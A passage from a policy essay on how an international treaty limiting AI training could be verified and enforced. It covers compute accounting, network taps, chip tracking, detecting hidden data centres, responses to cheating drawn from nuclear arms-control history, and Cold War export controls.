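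Even with effective, affordable monitoring, racing remains an equilibrium, because a party that expects the other to race does better by racing too. The model therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that governments would choose it. Their choice would depend heavily on what they expect each other to do. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is on. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government that planned to break out would try to look relaxed.

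Gan's game also covers a single round of decisions, whereas real parties would face the same choice repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the parties then care more about what they gain in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation. However, faster development usually brings larger gains in the meantime too, so repetition would probably not help much unless the treaty rewarded compliance, perhaps with access to chips.

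This support weakens as AGI gets closer, because there are fewer future rounds to protect. Tan similarly expects verification to slow a race during development but to bring instability at the end, when a party could break out. Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the invented example where the danger from accelerating counts as a loss of 1, suppose the winner had to give the loser 3, leaving them with 7 and 5 instead of 10 and 2. Accelerating against a careful rival would then bring a gain of only 0.5, less than the loss from the danger, so neither country would want to cheat. But a country with a decisive lead could refuse to share, and its rival could not force it to.

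## Could cheating be detected?

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. Whether the parties to an AI treaty could reach that figure depends on how a party cheats. It could train a forbidden model in a declared data centre, or hide some of its chips and train on those. Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites right away, but engineers are still developing the tools that would show what the chips were doing. Other countries would probably find a very large hidden data centre, but they could easily miss a cluster of a thousand chips.

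Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a rational cheat will choose the route with the weakest checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs at declared sites but only 20% of hidden clusters, the cheat will hide chips, and the whole system will be only about 20% effective.

### Checking a declared data centre

The simplest check is to count the chips. Inspectors would compare their count with the owner's declaration, then install cameras to check that no chips leave the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately if they allowed the visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already requires nuclear facilities to list the amount, form and location of each item of nuclear material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping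 IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a similar list of hardware for data centres but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

A large site with 10,000 H100s, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. The owner would record which jobs used that capacity, and inspectors would check whether enough chip time was left over for a forbidden run. This method, known as compute accounting, works much better with a high limit than with a low one. If inspectors could not account for 1% of the site's computing, about 10²³ FLOP a month would be unexplained. That would add up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in ten months, but would take about 80 years to reach 10²⁶.

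The crude but reliable remedy in MIRI's draft is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot vouch for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to be enough for controlling declared sites, because inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power. Switching off chips would be expensive for their owners, though, so better verification tools would make a treaty easier to accept.

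The owner's records could also be false. To test them, inspectors can pick a piece of a recorded job at random and run it again. With the same starting model, data and code, the result should match the one on record. Suppose that 1% of the records are false. The chance that k random re-runs will hit at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is about 95% for 300 re-runs. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 re-runs have about a 26% chance. Sampling is therefore good at exposing large frauds but can miss small ones. The calculation also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, since a cheat might design code and data to pass the test.

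Re-running a job requires the model, its training data and sometimes customers' messages, and no company would want to hand these to a foreign inspector. To avoid this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices called network taps on every wire between the data centre and the outside world. The taps would turn the passing data into hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the owner kept the data.

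Later, the inspectors would choose some of the hashes at random and ask the owner to produce the data behind them. The owner could not substitute other data, because the hashes would not match. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes, the owner would then enter the data into a secure facility, which would check it and give the inspectors an answer in a form both sides had agreed on in advance. That answer could be as short as "pass" or "fail".

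Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. But these taps would miss a secret training run that stayed inside the building. Taps between the chips could catch it, though they would have to handle far more data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds other defences, including memory wipes, which could erase a half-trained model.

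Another approach is to make large training runs physically difficult. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's questions and answers are mostly text, which takes little data to send. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The owner could still serve customers, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

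Finally, chips could report what they ran and roughly where they are. In on-chip attestation, a chip records what it ran and signs the record with a secret key stored inside it. Its signals could also show its approximate location, because they take longer to reach a distant server. Anyone who extracted the key could forge both kinds of report. Each government would also have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies, or find a way to check them.

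### Six layers and what is missing

Baker and colleagues sort the main verification methods into six layers. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so if one failed, the others would still provide some protection.

| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record and sign what each chip ran | Basic versions exist, but are probably hackable |
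| Network taps | Capture the data that chips exchange | Early trials, with methods of analysis unfinished |
| Sensors | Estimate computing from power use and similar signals | Early trials, with large errors still likely |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | In use, but nobody outside knows how well it works |

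Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets one party run an agreed test on another's model without seeing the model. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic. A treaty would need much more secure versions, because the attacker would be a government with physical possession of the chips.

The trials of external devices are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the engineering firm is testing network taps and re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is building a testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded institute tries to defeat the monitoring. The institute will publish the results, including the failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*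 sets a target of estimating computing from power use to within 10%. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 10% error would be about 10²⁴ FLOP a month. Power meters that accurate would help enforce a high limit, but on their own they could miss a breach of MIRI's lower one.

Political interest in these tools has grown faster than the tools have developed. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and developing ways for intelligence agencies to monitor compute without the other country's help. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought most of the technical methods needed years of work. *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate of one or two years for the necessary devices.

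Until then, a treaty would depend heavily on inspectors and on the three layers that rely on people. These layers are less independent of one another than the technical ones, because a project with a small, loyal staff could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies at once. Such a project might still leave signals for an intelligence agency to intercept.

Some limits would remain hard to check even with all six layers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable methods for many kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. This is awkward for the United States and China, because the pledges they have discussed so far concern how their armed forces use AI. A cap on training would require much more of both countries, but inspectors would have a better chance of verifying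 it.

### Chips that nobody declared

A party that left chips out of its declaration would avoid most of these checks. To find undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips as well as looking for secret data centres. Several data centres can work together on one training run, so an inspector who finds one may have found only part of the project. There are also far fewer chip suppliers to monitor than data centres.

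Newly made chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten note that AI chips need a special kind of memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Inspectors at a few factories could follow each chip until it reached a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. If they are right, a hidden stock could hardly grow after the treaty began, and inspectors would mainly need to find the chips that already existed.

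Those chips are harder to account for. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them. It matched only about 15% to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Governments could do better by demanding the manufacturers' sales records.

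*Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project expects China and the United States to locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and customer records would lead to many of the others. Alexander applies the percentage to each country separately, so each could be hiding up to 1.5% of its own chips.

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the world total, or 0.5% of the half that the scenario devotes to AI research. It would be 1.5% of China's chips if China had about 33 million. The denominator matters because 1.5% of the world total would be 3 million H100-equivalents, six times what the project has.

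Chip smuggling suggests that 98.5% may be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That is roughly 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly reported cases account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI assumes these are only a fraction of the total.

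Sales records would show many smuggled chips in the wrong country. In one alleged case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest may have been missing, and the count could not show where they had gone. If China wanted to cheat on a treaty, using smuggled chips would be an obvious first step.

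Governments would also look for the buildings that house the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling equipment is the best clue. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which would look strange on a building that small. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips, however, looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

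A test with satellite images gave a similar result. A computer program written to recognise data centres found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. This is one study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if sites were deliberately concealed, nobody could confidently rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

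Electricity records are a less distinctive sign of a data centre than cooling is. A data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as a data centre with 100 chips. Inspectors would also need the local power company's records, which a cheating government could withhold or falsify. Plan A's covert stock would need about 500 megawatts if its chips were as efficient as the H100. Its owner could spread that over 50 sites of 10 megawatts, but would then have more staff and buildings to hide.

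Insiders might reveal violations that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Biopreparat is a discouraging example, because it operated for fifteen years before Pasechnik defected.

Nuclear inspectors compare sources because each one is weak on its own. According to Krawec, they check what a state reports against what they measure on site and what they learn elsewhere, for example from trade data, scientific papers and news. A public database for AI could combine sources in the same way, and starting one would not require any government's permission. It would be incomplete, but it might show that a company was importing more cooling equipment than its declared data centres needed.

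### What a hidden stock could do

It is easy to calculate how quickly a hidden cluster could break a limit on training compute. Assume again that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in use. Sixteen chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would need

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or about 18 days, to reach the level where the draft requires approval. A hundred times as much computing, 10²⁴ FLOP, would take them five years. (The shorter times that Scher and colleagues give, a week and two years, assume that the chips run at full rated speed.) Larger clusters are much faster:

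| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 50 seconds | 83 minutes | 6 days |

These times assume that all the chips can work together efficiently, which would be hard for 500,000 chips scattered over many sites. But a thousand chips in a building that looks like a supermarket could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. To rule out a hidden cluster of that size by counting, inspectors would have to account for 99.995% of the world's 20.2 million chips. If they found 98.5%, about 300,000 would still be missing. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to catch uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a violation this small might also escape most of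 the layers.

A higher limit on training compute is easier to enforce, but it lets companies legally train much more powerful models. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above some amount of compute, ranging from MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷. Ten thousand hidden chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while Plan A's covert stock of 500,000 could reach it in about two months.

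A party could break the limit without gaining a dangerous lead. A small secret training run could breach MIRI's treaty and still produce a model worse than many that anyone can already download. To get ahead, a covert project would have to carry out many experiments and large training runs over several years.

The AI Futures Project expects a covert AI project to progress slowly. Under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter from the plan's side wrote that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. The commenter put the chance of a covert project secretly matching the best human experts before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance of the deal collapsing or badly eroding by then at about 50%. *Introducing Plan A* says hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. All these estimates depend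 on how fast algorithms improve and how much a covert project learns from the research that Plan A would publish.

### Why detection gets harder

Better algorithms could let a covert project shrink until it is undetectable. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 after about two years and 1,000 after about four. It would shrink from a huge industrial site to a building with ordinary cooling without becoming less capable. MIRI's restrictions on research would slow this algorithmic progress, but they would be hard to enforce.

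Distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model, weakens a limit in another way. The sites have to exchange data over slower connections, which usually reduces efficiency, but engineers are finding ways to exchange less data. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. A party that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to accept the lower efficiency, so inspectors might need to monitor fairly small data centres. Techniques for exchanging less data would also weaken the plan to keep chips separate by allowing only slow connections between them.

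In principle, a government could also train AI on ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers this impractical today because a useful project would need 5–10% of all the computers in the world, far too many to use in secret. Plan A suggests that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to cap it, redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or both. Such rules would affect far more people than a treaty covering a few hundred data centres.

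Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep any fixed level of AI ability out of reach forever. It could still show governments what the most advanced models can do and give them time to prepare defences before others catch up. That may be enough for Plan A, but not for MIRI's open-ended treaty.

### When better monitoring means better spying

A government trying to keep up with these changes would want to see more of its rival's computing, including things that have nothing to do with compliance. Daley notes that someone monitoring chip counts, network traffic and usage could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Better AI would make both monitoring and spying more effective. A system that can spot a forbidden training run could also combine compliance data with satellite images,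 job advertisements and shipping records to work out a laboratory's plans.

When a government discloses less because it fears spying, opponents of the treaty in the rival country can use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which make that government more afraid of spying. Daley argues that because of this feedback loop, a better monitoring tool can make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's remedy is filterability, which means that the compliance signal can be separated from the secret. The equipment itself should release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, because an inspector's promise to ignore irrelevant information would not be enough. The inspected country should be able to confirm that the equipment releases nothing else. Engineers should also test how much someone could learn by combining the answers to many questions.

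The proposal for hashes and a secure testing facility is an attempt at this. Its weak point is the facility, which has to handle the owner's most valuable data while giving the inspectors results they can trust. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole system could withstand a government determined to spy. Filtering also doesn't limit national intelligence, which is one of the six layers, so even if the treaty's own equipment leaked nothing, each country would still try to learn the other's secrets by other means.

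Daley also wants the two countries to test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate a treaty. They would agree in advance on what kinds of cheating to test for, and independent teams would repeat the tests. Opponents could still say the remaining risk was too high, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection every time an agreement came close. Scientists from many countries spent two decades on similar work for the 1996 nuclear test ban, developing and trying out much of its monitoring system before governments agreed on the treaty. AI changes too fast for that, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin with unofficial exercises.

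## What happens when a party cheats or leaves?

When monitoring reveals a violation, governments still have to decide how to respond. Iklé (1961), in *After Detection – What?*, argued that a state tempted to cheat worries less about getting caught than about what other states will do next. If it expects them to do nothing, even excellent inspectors won't deter it.

Gan's model of an AI pause shows how much this matters. A 32% chance of detection was enough there because the other party was certain to restart its own programme once it knew. Suppose instead that it would respond only with probability r. If q is the chance of detection, cheating stops paying when

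q × r ≥ 0.32.

If a response is only 50% likely, q has to be 64%, but the parties in Gan's example could raise it to at most 49%. With q at 49%, a response would have to be about 65% likely.

The possible responses run from a private question to a military attack:

| Response | What it could mean for AI | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | Asking about unexplained computing in a joint commission | The accused can stall |
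| Publicity | Publishing the evidence | May reveal how spies got it |
| Suspending one's own limits | Restarting paused training runs | May end the treaty |
| Trade and chip restrictions | Cutting off chips and chip-making machines | Slow if the cheat already has chips |
| Sabotage | Corrupting a training run or disabling a data centre | The target may repair the damage or retaliate |
| Attack | Bombing data centres or power stations | Could start a war |

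### Settling a complaint quietly

Private talks settled most technical complaints under the US–Russian missile treaties, and sometimes much more serious ones. START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Inspectors were supposed to be able to tell a new type from an old one, but the RS-24 and the Topol-M were essentially identical.

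Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. Washington apparently decided not to pursue it. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the new launchers with paint and attach a red box to the front of each RS-24 canister so inspectors could tell them apart.

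The treaty survived only because the United States tolerated a serious breach. A government that wanted good relations with its rival might also tolerate an oversized training run. That would be riskier if the run gave the rival a lead that was hard to reverse.

The missile treaties could tolerate some cheating because the parties designed them to. According to Podvig and Woolf, each treaty was normally meant to withstand a significant violation and still leave the other side enough time to respond. They consider this ability to respond essential to keeping an agreement stable. For an AI pause, this probably means keeping research teams together and chips in working order so that a party can restart quickly. But these preparations would also help a party that planned to break out.

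### Iran

Iran's nuclear programme has met nearly every response in the table. Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear sites that the government had not declared, and inspectors later confirmed some of the group's claims. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not formally find Iran in breach of its inspection agreement until September 2005. The Security Council then passed six resolutions making demands of Iran, which ignored most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

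Sanctions and sabotage slowed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts trace to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and kept expanding the programme.

A bargain with Iran worked better for a while. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Iran complied, but on 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would bring its sanctions back. Reports from the IAEA and the remaining governments indicated that Iran kept complying until July 2019, when inspectors began to find it over the limits. In February 2021 Iran also ended the extra monitoring that the deal required.

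Iran argued that a paragraph in the deal let it stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany rejected this argument, but the Congressional Research Service quotes the US government as accepting that the terms allowed it. The United States, not Iran, walked out of a working agreement, although Iran's earlier record was poor and it might not have kept the deal indefinitely.

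The deal was unusual in that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a significant breach, the Council had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and they would return unless it passed, so a veto could only help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany triggered this mechanism, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025, and UN sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China could not prevent it, although they and Iran deny that it was legal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020 and failed, because the other participants argued that it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

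An AI treaty could copy this design. Access to chips, for example, could lapse after a complaint unless the parties voted to continue it. That would get around the vetoes in MIRI's draft, though a party could abuse it by complaining without good reason.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran before the sanctions returned. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach again, this time for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant, DW reported. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the war, which lasted 12 days.

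Inspectors have not been able to return to the bombed sites, so they cannot say what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% needed for weapons. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this amount could make as many as ten bombs. The agency also does not know exactly where the new plant is. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that in November 2025 the agency's board asked Iran for information about the stockpile, and Iran formally cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume.

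The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA then stopped almost all its inspections there. In June, Washington and Tehran negotiated a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The memorandum collapsed within weeks.

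On 9 September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first time it had done so in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that new penalties were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

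Iran told the U.N. nuclear agency in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the February attack. Iranian legislators have also drafted bills to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which only North Korea has left, and a senior legislator said parliament could pass them quickly (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Iran's foreign ministry said the government had not decided to withdraw, according to the Russian-language site Vestnik Kavkaza. As of 5 December, efforts to mediate an end to the war had stalled, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) reported.

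The bombing seems to have stopped enrichment, at least for a time. The US Director of National Intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed it, and Iran's foreign minister said the uranium was under rubble. But inspectors could measure the stockpile before the attacks, and now nobody outside Iran can be sure where all of it is.

Attacking an AI project could leave a similar gap. Bombs would destroy the chips in a data centre, but the owner could already have copied a trained model elsewhere, which is much easier than moving 440 kilograms of uranium. An attack would therefore work best early in a training run, when the evidence against the project would also be weakest.

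### Leaving openly

In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, without accusing Russia of cheating. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never come into force. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, such as the RS-24 that Russia tested in 2007.

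No crisis followed, probably because missile defences take many years to build and Russia had more than enough warheads to overwhelm the early ones. A country leaving an AI treaty might gain an advantage much sooner. In Gan's example, a follower two years into a pause could catch up with the leader in under six months, so it might not wait out the one-year notice period that MIRI's draft requires.

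The INF Treaty ended after a long dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but it allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested at ranges over 500 km if they used a fixed launcher. American officials concluded that Russia had tested the 9M729 at over 500 km using a fixed launcher, and then at shorter range using the mobile launcher used in service. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests used a different missile.

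Podvig and Woolf believe that the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. It showed some of this evidence to its NATO allies but never to Russia or the public. The United States first raised the matter in 2013 and made its accusation public in 2014, but did not name the missile until late 2017. The treaty's commission did not formally meet on the question until late 2016. Inspections had ended in 2001, so nobody could measure the missile.

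Russia made counter-accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Europe could also fire cruise missiles. The Obama administration wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing how to fix it. Russia would not, although the Soviet Union had eventually admitted its violation over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

The American withdrawal in 2019 punished Russia very little, since Russia already had the missile and could now deploy it without breaking any treaty. The United States regained the right to build similar missiles. The withdrawal came six years after the first American complaint, about 12 times the six-month lead that Gan gives the leader at the start of an AI pause. An AI treaty would need a much quicker way to present evidence, and the parties might have to decide in advance which intelligence they would reveal.

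New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, broke down more gradually. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine, but his government said it would still observe the warhead limit. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data on missiles and bombers. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

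This response was measured, since the United States withdrew roughly what Russia had withdrawn, but it left both sides knowing less about each other's forces. The equivalent for AI would be for a country to close its data centres to inspectors when the other side does, which would feed the fear of a secret project that could restart the race.

Russia suspended New START, but the United States left the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal on its own initiative, and formally ended the INF Treaty after a Russian violation. So an AI treaty would also need a response to American defection or withdrawal. Chip restrictions would be difficult to use against the United States because the main suppliers are either American or based in Taiwan and the Netherlands, which depend on it for much of their security.

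### Threatening to destroy a rival's computers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose a response that needs neither a treaty nor a court. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. States would not make such a bid because they would know that rivals would respond this way.

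The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the great powers are already close to this position with AI, because data centres are large and hard to defend. To make it more stable, they propose that governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and tell one another more about their projects.

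The threat of sabotage works only against projects that a rival can find. It might deter a state from building an enormous data centre for superintelligence, but a few thousand hidden chips would be much harder to hit. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to scatter and bury its chips, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

Plan A would make the threat part of the deal: a country that destroyed the other's compute would lose its own in return. This is a harsher punishment than restarting a race. In Gan's example, a caught cheater still receives 1.0 from racing. If losing its compute left the cheater with nothing, and the other side was certain to act, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to about 22% (0.7 ÷ 3.2).

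In the comments under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic doubts that either government could tell when to use this power. Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear warning, because radars can detect missiles in flight and each side knows that the other can detect them too. The sign that an AI project was getting out of hand would be more like a judgment from a panel of experts known for disagreeing.

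An invented example shows why a weak alarm is dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that the rival attempts a breakout. The alarm catches 90% of attempts but also goes off by mistake in 5% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

If a government acted on every alarm, it would usually destroy both countries' data centres for nothing. If it waited for stronger evidence, it might act too late, and a rival that expected it to hesitate would be less afraid to cheat.

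A government could also use the power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic suggests that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, Beijing might gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' compute. Chinese leaders might worry about an unstable American president triggering it. Either fear could keep a country from signing.

The prospect of mutual destruction would deter a party that had been cheating all along much less than an honest one. In Plan A's scenario, the cheater's 500,000 or so hidden H100-equivalents would survive a strike on the declared data centres, and it would go from holding a small fraction of the world's compute to possibly holding the largest stock left. The number of chips each side could hide therefore matters a great deal to the plan.

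### Inspections without an accusation

The milder responses have a different weakness because they depend on some government making the first complaint. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They found that states tend not to use their right to demand an inspection when a great power protects the suspected violator.

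The proposed remedy for AI is a new international inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, cloud service use and data that companies volunteer. If the figures for a site looked wrong, an inspection would follow automatically, without any state having to accuse another. States could still request inspections, and the largest sites would get routine visits.

This could make it politically easier to ask questions. Findings from a neutral body would also be harder to dismiss as politically motivated, although Iran's ambassador called the IAEA board's vote in September a "political tool". Automatic triggers are much better suited to inspections than to destruction, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary visit. The visits might still expose secrets, so a state could object to frequent inspections.

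The parties would have to agree beforehand on what triggers an inspection, which might be difficult. A low threshold would lead to inspections of many innocent sites, but a party could learn to stay just below a high one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to calibrate the triggers, and they expect inspection rules to need continuous revision because AI changes every 6 to 24 months.

The scheme is also designed for a treaty with many members. If the suspected party were the United States or China, it could still refuse an inspection, whatever had triggered it. But the refusal would be quick and public, so the other members would not need six years to establish that they had a problem. They would then have to choose one of the stronger responses.

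## How did the Soviet Union and the nuclear holdouts manage alone?

MIRI's draft treaty would bar sales of needed technology to any state that stayed outside it, which is one of the milder responses. Governments tried this during the Cold War, with mixed results. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and spacecraft largely without Western suppliers, but it never caught up in computers. The four nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) all had some foreign help.

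### The computer embargo

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed by consensus on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. The lists included advanced computers because modern weapons depend on them. Time reported that the U.S. government blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

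The embargo had large gaps. According to a CIA memorandum from the early 1970s, published by the National Security Archive, the United States, France, Britain and Japan had already supplied machinery for making key parts of the main Soviet computer family. The Soviet Union had also acquired much of the Western equipment it needed to make integrated circuits, despite CoCom's rules.

### Copying IBM

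Soviet scientists devised electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists, according to a declassified CIA assessment. Its analysts thought the industry's worst problems were in mass-producing computers and getting them widely used, rather than in designing them. The BESM-6, a Soviet design of the 1960s, came close to the Western state of the art without passing it. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history, this is why Soviet planners stopped trying to outdo the West and decided to copy its best machines.

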